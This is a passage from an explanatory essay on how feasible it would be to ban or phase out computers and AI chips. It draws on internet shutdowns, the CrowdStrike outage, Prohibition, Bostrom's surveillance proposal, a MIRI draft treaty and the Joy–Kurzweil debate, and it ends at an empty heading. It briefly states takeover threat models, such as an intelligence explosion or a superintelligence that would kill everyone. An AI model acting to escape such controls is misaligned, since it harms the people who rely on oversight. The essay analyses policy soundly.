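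UNAMA's interviewees linked at least 11 deaths to the shutdown. Three children died in a hospital in Zabul because staff could not reach relatives to fetch blood. Five malnourished children died in Badghis on the first night, when a hospital was short of staff and could not call in its doctors. In Laghman, a hospital's ambulance had broken down, and a baby died while a messenger travelled to the provincial centre for help. At least two elderly people died after delays at a border crossing. Nobody has compared these figures with deaths on ordinary days, so they are a poor estimate of how many deaths the shutdown caused.

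People improvised quickly. The police used high-frequency radio and sent messengers on motorcycles. Some traders bought Iranian SIM cards near the border. A dairy seller took taxis to see the shopkeepers she usually phoned, and broke even.

The Taliban leader Akhundzada faced no election or free press, but his own government reversed his network shutdown within two days. The prime minister had the network switched back on after ministers in Kabul argued that a long blackout would cripple banking and state services, according to a BBC investigation that Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026) summarises.

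The financial cost of the shutdown is uncertain. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan’s Digital Blackout* (2025) gives a modelled loss of $22 million to $44 million a day. Figures in the World Bank's *Afghanistan Economic Monitor* (2025) imply that the whole economy produces about $60 million a day, so the upper estimate would mean that nearly three-quarters of it stopped, which is hard to believe in a country with so many farmers. In October, exports rose 13 per cent on the previous month and government revenue rose 2.4 per cent. The shutdown had no obvious effect on either, though the harvest and a border closure affected both.

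A computer ban would go further than Afghanistan's national shutdown, because it would also remove the machines that kept working in hospitals and offices. A richer country would have more to lose. But a government could announce a permanent ban years ahead, whereas Afghans had no public warning of the shutdown.

Multiplying a daily loss does not give the cost of a permanent ban, because people adapt over time. Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports an estimate by Simon Migliano of the research group Top10VPN that Iran's shutdown cost $37.4 million a day from 8 January 2026. A year at that rate would come to $13.7 billion. But Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* stops counting losses from a blocked social network after a year, on the assumption that users move to other platforms. People would adapt more slowly to a computer ban,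 because they would have no other platform to move to.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

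*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by checking whether their systems still responded over the internet. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were used directly in patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. In the larger of the study's two sets of measurements, 58 per cent of the outages ended within six hours and 8 per cent lasted more than two days. Repairs were slow because someone had to go to each computer. The researchers did not measure what happened to patients.

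The failure grounded aircraft even though it disabled fewer than one Windows computer in a hundred, which suggests that the share of machines a ban removes is a poor guide to the harm it does. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent loss, because hospitals postponed operations and airlines rebooked passengers knowing that the machines would work again.

### The chip shortage and Taiwan

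The chip shortage of 2021 shows the effect of too few new machines. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the pandemic and then could not get enough when demand recovered. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. Many of the missing parts were cheap controllers. The US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

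Manufacturers found a few substitutes during the 2021 chip shortage. Peugeot, for example, fitted some cars with needle speedometers instead of digital ones. Chipmakers sold more chips that year than in any earlier year, so the disruption came from supply growing too slowly, whereas a production ban would end supply entirely. Existing cars would still run, as they did in 2021, unless the government banned them too.

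Estimates of what would happen if Taiwan's chip output stopped come closer to a production ban. They vary partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's contract chipmakers stop for a year | $490 billion in electronics makers' revenue |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade of Taiwan | Up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue of companies that depend on its chips |
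| Avril Haines, US Director of National Intelligence, 2023 | Taiwan's chip production stops | $600 billion to more than $1 trillion a year for the first few years |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War over Taiwan | $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output |

The revenue figures can overstate the real loss to the economy. If a $30,000 car cannot leave the factory because it lacks a $1 chip, the carmaker loses $30,000 in revenue but also saves on materials. Bloomberg's figure includes financial shocks and lost trade along with missing chips. All four figures are for a world that keeps its existing computers and can build factories elsewhere. According to the 2021 estimate, replacing Taiwan's capacity would take at least three years and cost $350 billion. Under a permanent worldwide ban, nobody could replace it, so the losses would last until people had learned to do without chips.

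### Why speed matters separately from scope

A payment system illustrates how much depends on having substitutes ready. Around 1950, a skilled bookkeeper at Bank of America could update about 2,000 accounts a day. Suppose a country has 10 million adults who each make two payments a day. Every payment changes two accounts, the payer's and the payee's, so the banks need 40 million updates a day and 20,000 bookkeepers. If sorting, carrying and checking the paper takes another 40,000 people, the total is 60,000 clerks. If the country can train 10,000 a year, it needs six years to train them all.

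| Schedule | Payments lost | Wages paid to idle clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the banks' computers now and start training | Three years' worth | None |
| Train for six years, then remove all the computers | None | $5.4 billion |
| Remove computers branch by branch as clerks qualify | None | None |

In the top row, the clerks' capacity rises steadily from zero to full over six years, so on average half the payments fail during that time, although cash would replace some of them. In the middle row, the average clerk waits three years for work, on an assumed wage of $30,000 a year. The bottom row is too optimistic, because branches with computers would have to deal with branches without them for six years, and running two systems side by side costs money.

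Whichever schedule it chose, after six years the country has no computers in its banks and pays its clerks $1.8 billion a year. Going slowly avoids most of the damage from the transition, including the kind that Butler's professor expected to kill mankind in six weeks, but the permanent losses depend on how much the government removes. It also doesn't help patients who need a CT scan, unless somebody invents a scanner that works without a computer.

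### How officials would enforce a total ban

Under a selective phase-out, inspectors can use permitted computers to look for forbidden ones. Under a total ban, they would lose most methods for finding AI chips, because sales databases, satellite images and utility records all depend on computers. They would also lose their quickest ways to report a discovery and check which homes their colleagues had searched.

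The simplest solution, exempting the enforcers, would leave 1.6 million phones in use, because searching every home in a year would take that many inspectors, with a phone each. That is more than the million computers that would remain if removal were 99.99 per cent successful. If the phones lasted six years, the inspectors would need about 270,000 new ones a year. At least one chip factory would have to stay open, with its suppliers and engineers, and any of them could secretly sell chips or skills.

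An exemption of this kind turns the ban into a state monopoly on computing. It might be easy to understand and even to enforce, but a government with the only computers would have a great advantage over its citizens. The elder in *Dune* gives that kind of domination as the reason for the revolt against machines.

The Taliban have since tried the opposite, a ban that begins with the state's own staff. *Taliban declares war on smartphones* (Faizi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they ordered government employees, judges, police and soldiers to stop using smartphones. Only a written decree from Akhundzada could exempt anyone. Most civilians could keep their phones, though some universities and schools soon imposed their own bans. The Express Tribune's *Afghanistan's Taliban government imposes smartphone ban on government officials* (2026) noted that the communications ministry had reportedly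 denied the policy. In November Akhundzada banned smartphones for Taliban fighters, according to an Afghan report relayed by Sputnik's *Afghan Leader Bans Taliban Fighters From Using Smartphones* (2026).

Even the Afghan government, when it banned smartphones for its officials, left them simpler phones for calls and texts. South China Morning Post's *Afghan government workers face sack, jail after smartphone ban begins* (2026) reported an official as saying that staff would also remain available by email. The simpler phones and the machines that carry the email are also computers.

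A religious or social taboo would need fewer officials. If people thought it shameful to own a computer, neighbours would do much of the watching, and the ban could in principle stay total. But taboos may depend on machines too. A rabbinical committee in Israel approves "kosher" phones without internet access for strictly Orthodox Jews. These phones have had numbers from reserved ranges, so a school could tell from a parent's number whether the phone was approved. The phones need a computerised telephone network to issue those numbers and connect calls. A taboo also works only on machines that people recognise, and few would recognise the controller in a boiler as a computer, so without inspections nobody would know how many machines remained.

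Human inspectors with paper files could enforce the ban without exempting any computers, but it would take a very large number of them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, worked mainly on paper. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. At that ratio the world would need about 45 million inspectors. They could use some instruments that contain no computer. X-ray film would show a chip inside a boiler, and a simple radio receiver can sometimes pick up interference from a running processor.

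People can still fool inspectors. The Taliban listed employees' names and phone numbers, and security officials told members to destroy their smartphones and prove it on a form. Afghan Paper's *ممنوعیت موبایل هوشمند برای کارمندان دولتی طالبان* (2026) reports that most teachers in Khost province who were told to bring in their smartphones for smashing tried to find old phones to hand over instead. An official who counts broken phones cannot tell whether the owner has a better one at home. Paper messages are also slow. During the 2025 shutdown, the hospital in Laghman sent messages by motorcycle, and some took a full day to arrive. People hiding a network of computers could warn one another long before the police had passed on a tip.

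A government could let its inspectors keep their computers until everyone else's were gone, then destroy theirs too. The ban would then be total, but the inspectors would have only paper, film and simple radios to find anyone who built a new machine.

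## Getting people and states to comply

Inspectors working with paper records could search only a few homes at a time, so a total ban would depend on most people giving up their computers without being searched. Some would do it because they accepted the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed more than 1,500 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that belief in the authorities' legitimacy predicted obedience better than fear of punishment did. Everyone else would have to expect to lose more by cheating than they would gain.

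### Fear of punishment

The economist Gary Becker made the usual way of calculating this standard in 1968. Someone who weighs only gains and losses obeys the law if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden computer saves a shopkeeper $1,000 a year in bookkeeping, and that inspectors find 5 per cent of hidden computers each year. The penalty has to exceed $1,000 ÷ 0.05 = $20,000, or twenty times the gain. If inspectors found half the computers, $2,000 would do.

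There is a limit to how much a government can save by raising penalties instead of hiring inspectors. A shopkeeper with $10,000 cannot pay a fine of $20,000, so the government has to use prison, and juries may refuse to convict if the sentence seems absurd. Criminologists also tend to find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty.

Compliance gets harder to secure as more machines are seized, because each seizure makes the remaining ones more valuable. Suppose people would pay the same total for computing however few machines were left, so that halving the number doubles what each one earns. Suppose also that inspectors find the easy ones first, so that the chance of finding any particular remaining machine halves too.

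| Hidden machines left | Yearly gain from each | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 5 per cent | $20,000 |
| 500,000 | $2,000 | 2.5 per cent | $80,000 |
| 250,000 | $4,000 | 1.25 per cent | $320,000 |
| 125,000 | $8,000 | 0.625 per cent | $1.28 million |

The penalty quadruples each time the number of machines halves. It can't keep growing forever, since nobody would pay more for a computer than the same work costs by hand. Some machines, such as phones, would even lose value, because they are useless if nobody else has one. But a computer that keeps accounts or breaks codes works on its own, and is worth more to its owner if competitors have none.

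The use of large AI clusters is easier to deter. If a forbidden training run would earn a company $1 billion and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of noticing the data centre, a penalty of just over $1.1 billion would be enough, and some companies could pay it.

Governments can also reduce the gain from cheating. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, as a model for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs under a treaty. One of their harsher ideas is that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

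### Alcohol under US Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution forbade making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so the economists Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), inferred consumption from its effects, using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban. After 2021, Bitcoin mining in China also fell sharply and then partly recovered.

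Later estimates of the effect are mostly smaller. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10 to 20 per cent. Cirrhosis deaths are an awkward measure of drinking because they fall soon after people drink less, as the liver partly recovers, but can take decades to rise when people drink more again.

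Arrests for drunkenness respond faster to changes in drinking. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, by Dills, Jacobson and Miron, compares two sets of police figures, one from a group that supported Prohibition, covering up to 301 cities, and one from a group that opposed it, covering up to 599. Before 1920, both sets closely tracked known alcohol consumption (correlations of 0.89 and 0.95). Arrests had already been falling for years when Prohibition began. They reached their lowest point in 1920, rose again, and levelled off from 1923 at 36 to 52 per cent below their pre-1918 average.

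The main dispute is how much of that drop Prohibition caused. Dills and colleagues attribute a reduction of 20 to 30 per cent in 1920–22, and roughly none in 1923–25, to national Prohibition, after allowing for each city's own trend, state bans, taxes, incomes and the age of the population. Their figures stop eight years before repeal. They also allow for the federal tax on spirits, which few drinkers paid once legal sales had ended, so their estimate of the tax's effect may include some of Prohibition's. They acknowledge that the police may have changed how readily they arrested drunks.

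Opponents of Prohibition accept that drinking fell, but not by much. Mark Thornton's 1991 case against it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that Americans bought perhaps 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Miron (1999), in another paper called *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking. He offers three explanations and finds some support for the third: drinkers may not have cared much about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or illegal sellers may have evaded the law so cheaply that prices hardly rose.

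That explanation would not apply to new AI chips, which nobody can make at home. Bootleggers had to keep making whisky because customers drank it, but someone who hides a computer they already own can use it for years. Prohibition therefore probably makes stopping chip production look harder than it would be, and removing existing computers look easier.

Prohibition also failed politically while it still had some effect on health. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission that found less problem drinking in the early years, but also that many Americans felt the ban was an "intolerable abridgement of personal freedom". Wayne Hall argues in *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* (2010) that partial prohibitions have since brought large health benefits with acceptable social drawbacks and little enforcement.

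### Whether a few violators are enough

A law that reduces drinking by a third can prevent a good deal of harm even though millions break it. By contrast, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle argued that giving up a dangerous new technology, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He was answering Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. If 99.99 per cent of people comply, he argued, the technology passes to the 0.01 per cent who ignore such appeals, and he expects them to be the least responsible.

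Suppose 10,000 laboratories could develop something dangerous and one of them would misuse it. If the other 9,999 obey a ban, that one keeps working, as it would have without the ban, but the world loses whatever the others would have done to stop it, such as building defences. Merkle's objection therefore holds only if the irresponsible laboratory can succeed alone and the responsible ones would do more to stop it than to help it. They might help it by publishing results that it could copy.

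Whether a violator can succeed alone depends on the technology. Suppose someone could design a terrible weapon on an ordinary computer, and each of 10 billion computers has a one-in-10-billion chance of being used that way in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 63 per cent a year. If a ban removed 99.99 per cent of the machines at random, the chance would fall to 0.01 per cent, which contradicts the claim that a ban would be "not effective at all". Merkle would reply that the removal isn't random. If the would-be weapon designer is among those who keep a computer, the risk may not fall at all.

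His premise is much weaker for an AI model that needs thousands of chips and many specialists. If 99.99 per cent of AI chips were removed, the few left would be a threat mainly if someone gathered them in one place unnoticed. Specialists are even scarcer. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, so 0.01 per cent of them would be less than one person. The head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to develop a leading model. The need for so many chips and specialists offers less protection as algorithms improve and AI systems take over research. It offers none against a government that refuses to join, because that government can draw on a whole industry.

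The philosopher Max More made a broader attack on Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people, many of them poor or ill, would never agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, medicine and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are fairly easy to detect. If only the cautious gave up a technology, they would disarm themselves. More also thought relinquishment was wrong in itself, because it would condemn people to diseases that the new technologies might cure.

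More called voluntary relinquishment a fantasy and said that adding coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". He left the full argument about authoritarian control for another essay and only asserted the claim in this one. The claim is plausible for a total ban, which would require searching every home, but less plausible for the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, which few people would ever reach.

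### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in detail what such control might look like and argues that it could sometimes be worth having. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

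In Bostrom's main example, nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard instead discovers how to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason and somebody would publish it. Governments might also try to remove the ingredients, but metal is too important to give up, and broken glass would lie about for years even if the police confiscated window panes.

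Removing glass in this story is much like removing computers. The material is everywhere, almost everyone uses it harmlessly, and the ban exists because of what a few people might do. Punishment would not stop them all. Bostrom writes of an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. In the earlier formula, no F is large enough to deter them, even if p is 100 per cent. The police would have to catch them before they acted.

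Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would monitor everyone through a tag worn around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and audio to computers, which look for suspicious behaviour. If they find any, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and that savings from reduced crime might more than cover it.

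At $140 per person, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. That is enough only if computers do nearly all the monitoring. With one officer for every 180 people, the Stasi's ratio, the budget would cover at most $25,200 a year per officer, even if nothing were spent on tags. The system could therefore help enforce a ban on particular machines, but a total ban would make it illegal because it depends on computers.

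Bostrom concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular opinions. People who knew they were always on record might become bland and guarded. He also thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, which he considers a plausible minimum, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

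He does not propose this for the world as it is. He argues that surveillance and stronger global government have one large point in their favour, which counts for more the likelier a black ball is, but he leaves the overall balance open. He also does not support giving up technology in general, which he calls "exceedingly unpromising" and thinks would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded, because civilisation would stagnate permanently. He favours giving up only especially dangerous lines of work.

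Bostrom argues that a system like this would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, so governments might have to build it in advance and keep it switched off. He admits that this would give a future tyrant a ready-made tool. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it, but doesn't claim to know how well that would work.

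*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes Bostrom's surveillance proposal because it risks totalitarianism. After a reader objected that Bostrom would agree about this danger, the author admitted describing Bostrom's position too loosely. The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and worries about relying too heavily on government.

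These replies do not refute Bostrom's conditional claim that if anyone with a battery could destroy a city, some form of constant surveillance might be the only protection left. But the claim has little bearing on today's AI training, because inspectors can watch a few thousand large buildings rather than 8 billion people. It would be more relevant if a dangerous model could run on a phone.

### Why states would cheat

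Even perfect policing at home would not stop a government that wanted the machines for itself. The table gives invented scores for one state, where higher is better. Its rival has the same choices and scores.

| | Rival obeys the ban | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a state scores one point more by cheating. If both cheat for this reason, they score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had obeyed.

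Inspection can make cheating worth less than complying. Suppose inspectors discover cheating with probability d before the machines have done their work, and that the rival then abandons the ban too, so the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, which is less than the 3 for mutual compliance if d is above one third. If sanctions lower the discovered cheat's score to −2, d only has to be above one sixth.

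A total ban makes cheating more tempting, because a state with the world's only computers could read its rivals' codes and plan wars far better than they could. If that raises the score for undetected cheating from 4 to 10, and discovery still lowers it to 1, inspectors would have to detect cheating 78 per cent of the time to deter it, and they would have to do so without computers.

Scher and colleagues think the scores are different for superintelligence, because a government that secretly built it would die with everyone else and so gain nothing from cheating successfully. Inspection would then mainly reassure each government that its rival was not cheating in the mistaken belief that it would benefit. A government that expected to control the superintelligence would still score successful cheating as a 4.

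### Sanctions and force in the MIRI draft

The draft agreement deals with a suspected violation in steps:

1. A country that suspects another notifies it and the executive council. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the council can collect more documents, hold closed technical meetings or send inspectors.
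3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, countries can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Except in emergencies, countries should try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat is gone. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression or to retaliate for it.

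These rules would work best against small countries. China and the United States can each block the council's decisions, so it could never rule against either of them. However, the draft lets any member act on its own if it has credible evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In practice, China and the United States would each be restrained by what the other might do in response.

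The obvious objection is that this could start a war. The drafters cite precedents, including the Stuxnet computer virus that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They answer that countries attack threatening programmes whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that clear rules make the threat more credible and less likely to be abused. That is reasonable, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China has hundreds. A country outside the treaty would also never have promised not to retaliate.

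The steps may also be too slow, because a government that seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in three hours. The drafters considered destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and because they thought a harsher treaty was less likely to win support.

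Critics can also object that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by tracking researchers and gathering AI hardware in a few places. The drafters argue that superintelligence in a few hands would be worse, and they suggest strictly limiting the new powers, making their use public and sharing control among several countries. Sharing control protects countries from one another, but it does little for a dissident whose own government runs the local agency.

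A country may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it has to give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still be attacked afterwards if it works towards superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and has no similar requirement to give up equipment.

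A government that leaves because it wants superintelligence would want to keep its chips, so it would probably break the withdrawal rules too. The drafters acknowledge this and mention stronger options. China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or all new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also keep their data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

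### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. By the end of the 1970s, about seven countries had built or tested a bomb. Bostrom counted nine countries with nuclear weapons in 2019, and South Africa had built and dismantled six bombs.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which now has 191 members, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much, because Kennedy was warning of a danger rather than making a careful forecast, and because other things also slowed the spread. American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to build their own weapons, and the materials were hard to make. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

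North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s international inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and they asked for a special inspection. The American government considered bombing the reactor site in 1994 but feared an attack on Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery, so it negotiated a freeze instead. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

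Inspectors caught the violation more than a decade before the first test, but other governments still could not stop it without risks or losses they were unwilling to accept. Scher and colleagues discuss this failure openly. It matters more for their plan than it did for nuclear weapons, because a tenth nuclear power would be dangerous, but a single superintelligence, if they are right, would kill everyone. Non-proliferation did better than the forecasts of the 1960s predicted, but it failed several times by the standard the drafters set for AI.

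The nuclear treaty also offered its members help with peaceful nuclear power in return for complying. The MIRI draft copies this bargain by letting members keep AI chips for permitted uses while denying them to outsiders. A total ban on computers offers no such reward. It would also make governments give up machines they all use to collect taxes, whereas few ever needed plutonium for anything but weapons and reactors.

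### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government has committed to a ban on computing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

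Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed in early December to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none is law.

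China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger human survival. A similar fear motivates the MIRI draft, but the Qiushi essay is not binding on anyone.

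The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

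## Removing machines selectively and in stages

The promises of late 2026 cover only advanced AI. They depend on a government being able to restrict one kind of machine while people keep using the rest. When Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil debated relinquishment in 2000, they disagreed about whether this was possible.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, feared three fields: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large installations, but Joy expected these fields to let small groups do similar harm with knowledge alone. He also thought the products of these fields might copy themselves. He rejected building defences because a nanotechnological shield might attack the living things it was meant to protect. That left relinquishment, by which he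 meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

His model was biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 without waiting for anyone else and a treaty banned in 1972. The choice was unfortunate because the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly kept tens of thousands of people working on them. President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

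Joy acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to check, and argued that checking gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear programmes were fairly easy to monitor because their civilian and military sides were separable and tests released radioactivity. But companies were developing the new fields for profit, so inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. By this reasoning, a total ban on computers is in one respect easier to check than a partial one, since nobody could pass off forbidden computing as lawful.

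Joy never says exactly how much technology he wants to give up. He describes whole fields as dangerous but also writes of giving up "certain" technologies within them. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, took him to mean whole fields. Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had first alarmed him in a 1998 conversation. But he thought nobody could give up nanotechnology, because countless separate projects were making things smaller for different purposes.

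Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous capabilities and keeping the rest of the field. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline against building anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's design for self-copying machines that do not carry the instructions for making copies. Each machine has to get those instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them.

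Kurzweil also argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Terrorists would ignore a narrow ban too, but it would let responsible researchers keep working in the field, where they can build defences and may notice what others are doing. His argument also depends on the work being small enough to hide, which is true of a biology laboratory but not of a chip factory.

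Kurzweil offered computer viruses, which also copy themselves, as a test case. He put the damage they cause at much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, though he gave no source. Defenders had improved by dealing with many small attacks. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, but a stronger response would not help if the first attack were bad enough.

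A third computer scientist, Michael Dertouzos of MIT, argued in his debate with Kurzweil, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, that people have been incapable of judging where technologies are headed, and so should not relinquish one based on reasoning alone. This is a more serious problem for a selective phase-out than for a total ban, which requires no judgement about particular machines. Kurzweil answered that people can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make new germs without foreseeing every use of the technology. He is right about such clear cases, but Dertouzos's point is stronger for general-purpose AI, whose developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

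### Whether technology is a single system

The French historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that controlling individual technologies would be enough. In an essay he sent to a conference on whether people could still control technology rationally, he argued that people might be able to govern single technologies, but that "technique" as a whole had outgrown their control and threatened their freedom (described in Matlack, 2015). By "technique" he meant machines together with every rational method of making human activity more efficient.

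Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with bombs, put forward a blunter version. Joy and Kurzweil both condemned him and both quoted his manifesto. The passage in Kurzweil's essay calls modern technology "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one another". Its argument, which uses medicine as the example, has four steps:

1. Each modern technology depends on many others. Medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science.
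2. Advanced treatments need expensive equipment, which only a rich and technologically progressive society can provide.
3. People therefore cannot remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones.
4. They have to keep the whole system or give it all up.

Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology. Kurzweil wrote that Kaczynski was correct about how deeply its benefits and risks are entangled, and disagreed mainly about which are greater. This concession undermines Kurzweil's own proposal to give up self-copying machines and keep the rest of nanotechnology, which would be impossible if people could not separate the good parts from the bad. To defend the proposal, he has to reject the third step, at least for small parts, but he doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

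Dependence often runs in one direction. For example, a hospital scanner needs a power station, which can run without it. Governments phased lead out of petrol between the 1970s and 2021, and people kept driving because refiners and carmakers found other ways to stop engines knocking. Dates can also rule out dependence, because nothing hospitals did in 2021 can have depended on the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The second step shows only that medicine needs a rich society, which might stay rich without some of its products.

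Kaczynski's argument does hold when two technologies depend on each other. Chip factories run on computers, and computers need chips, so a government that removes either will eventually lose both.

Ellul's version is harder to answer, because he grants that people can govern individual technologies. Taking lead out of petrol did not weaken the search for efficiency that had put it there. The MIRI agreement faces the same problem with AI, since a limit on chips gives researchers a reason to find methods that need fewer. But removing lead from petrol did reduce the lead in children's blood, so a ban can be worth having even if another hazard comes along later.

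Joy was more troubled by another passage, in which Kaczynski described people letting machines make more decisions because the results are better, until the system is too complex for anyone to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Butler's professor had the same worry. If they are right, a kind of machine that people can remove today may be impossible to remove in twenty years.

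### A procedure for phasing out machines

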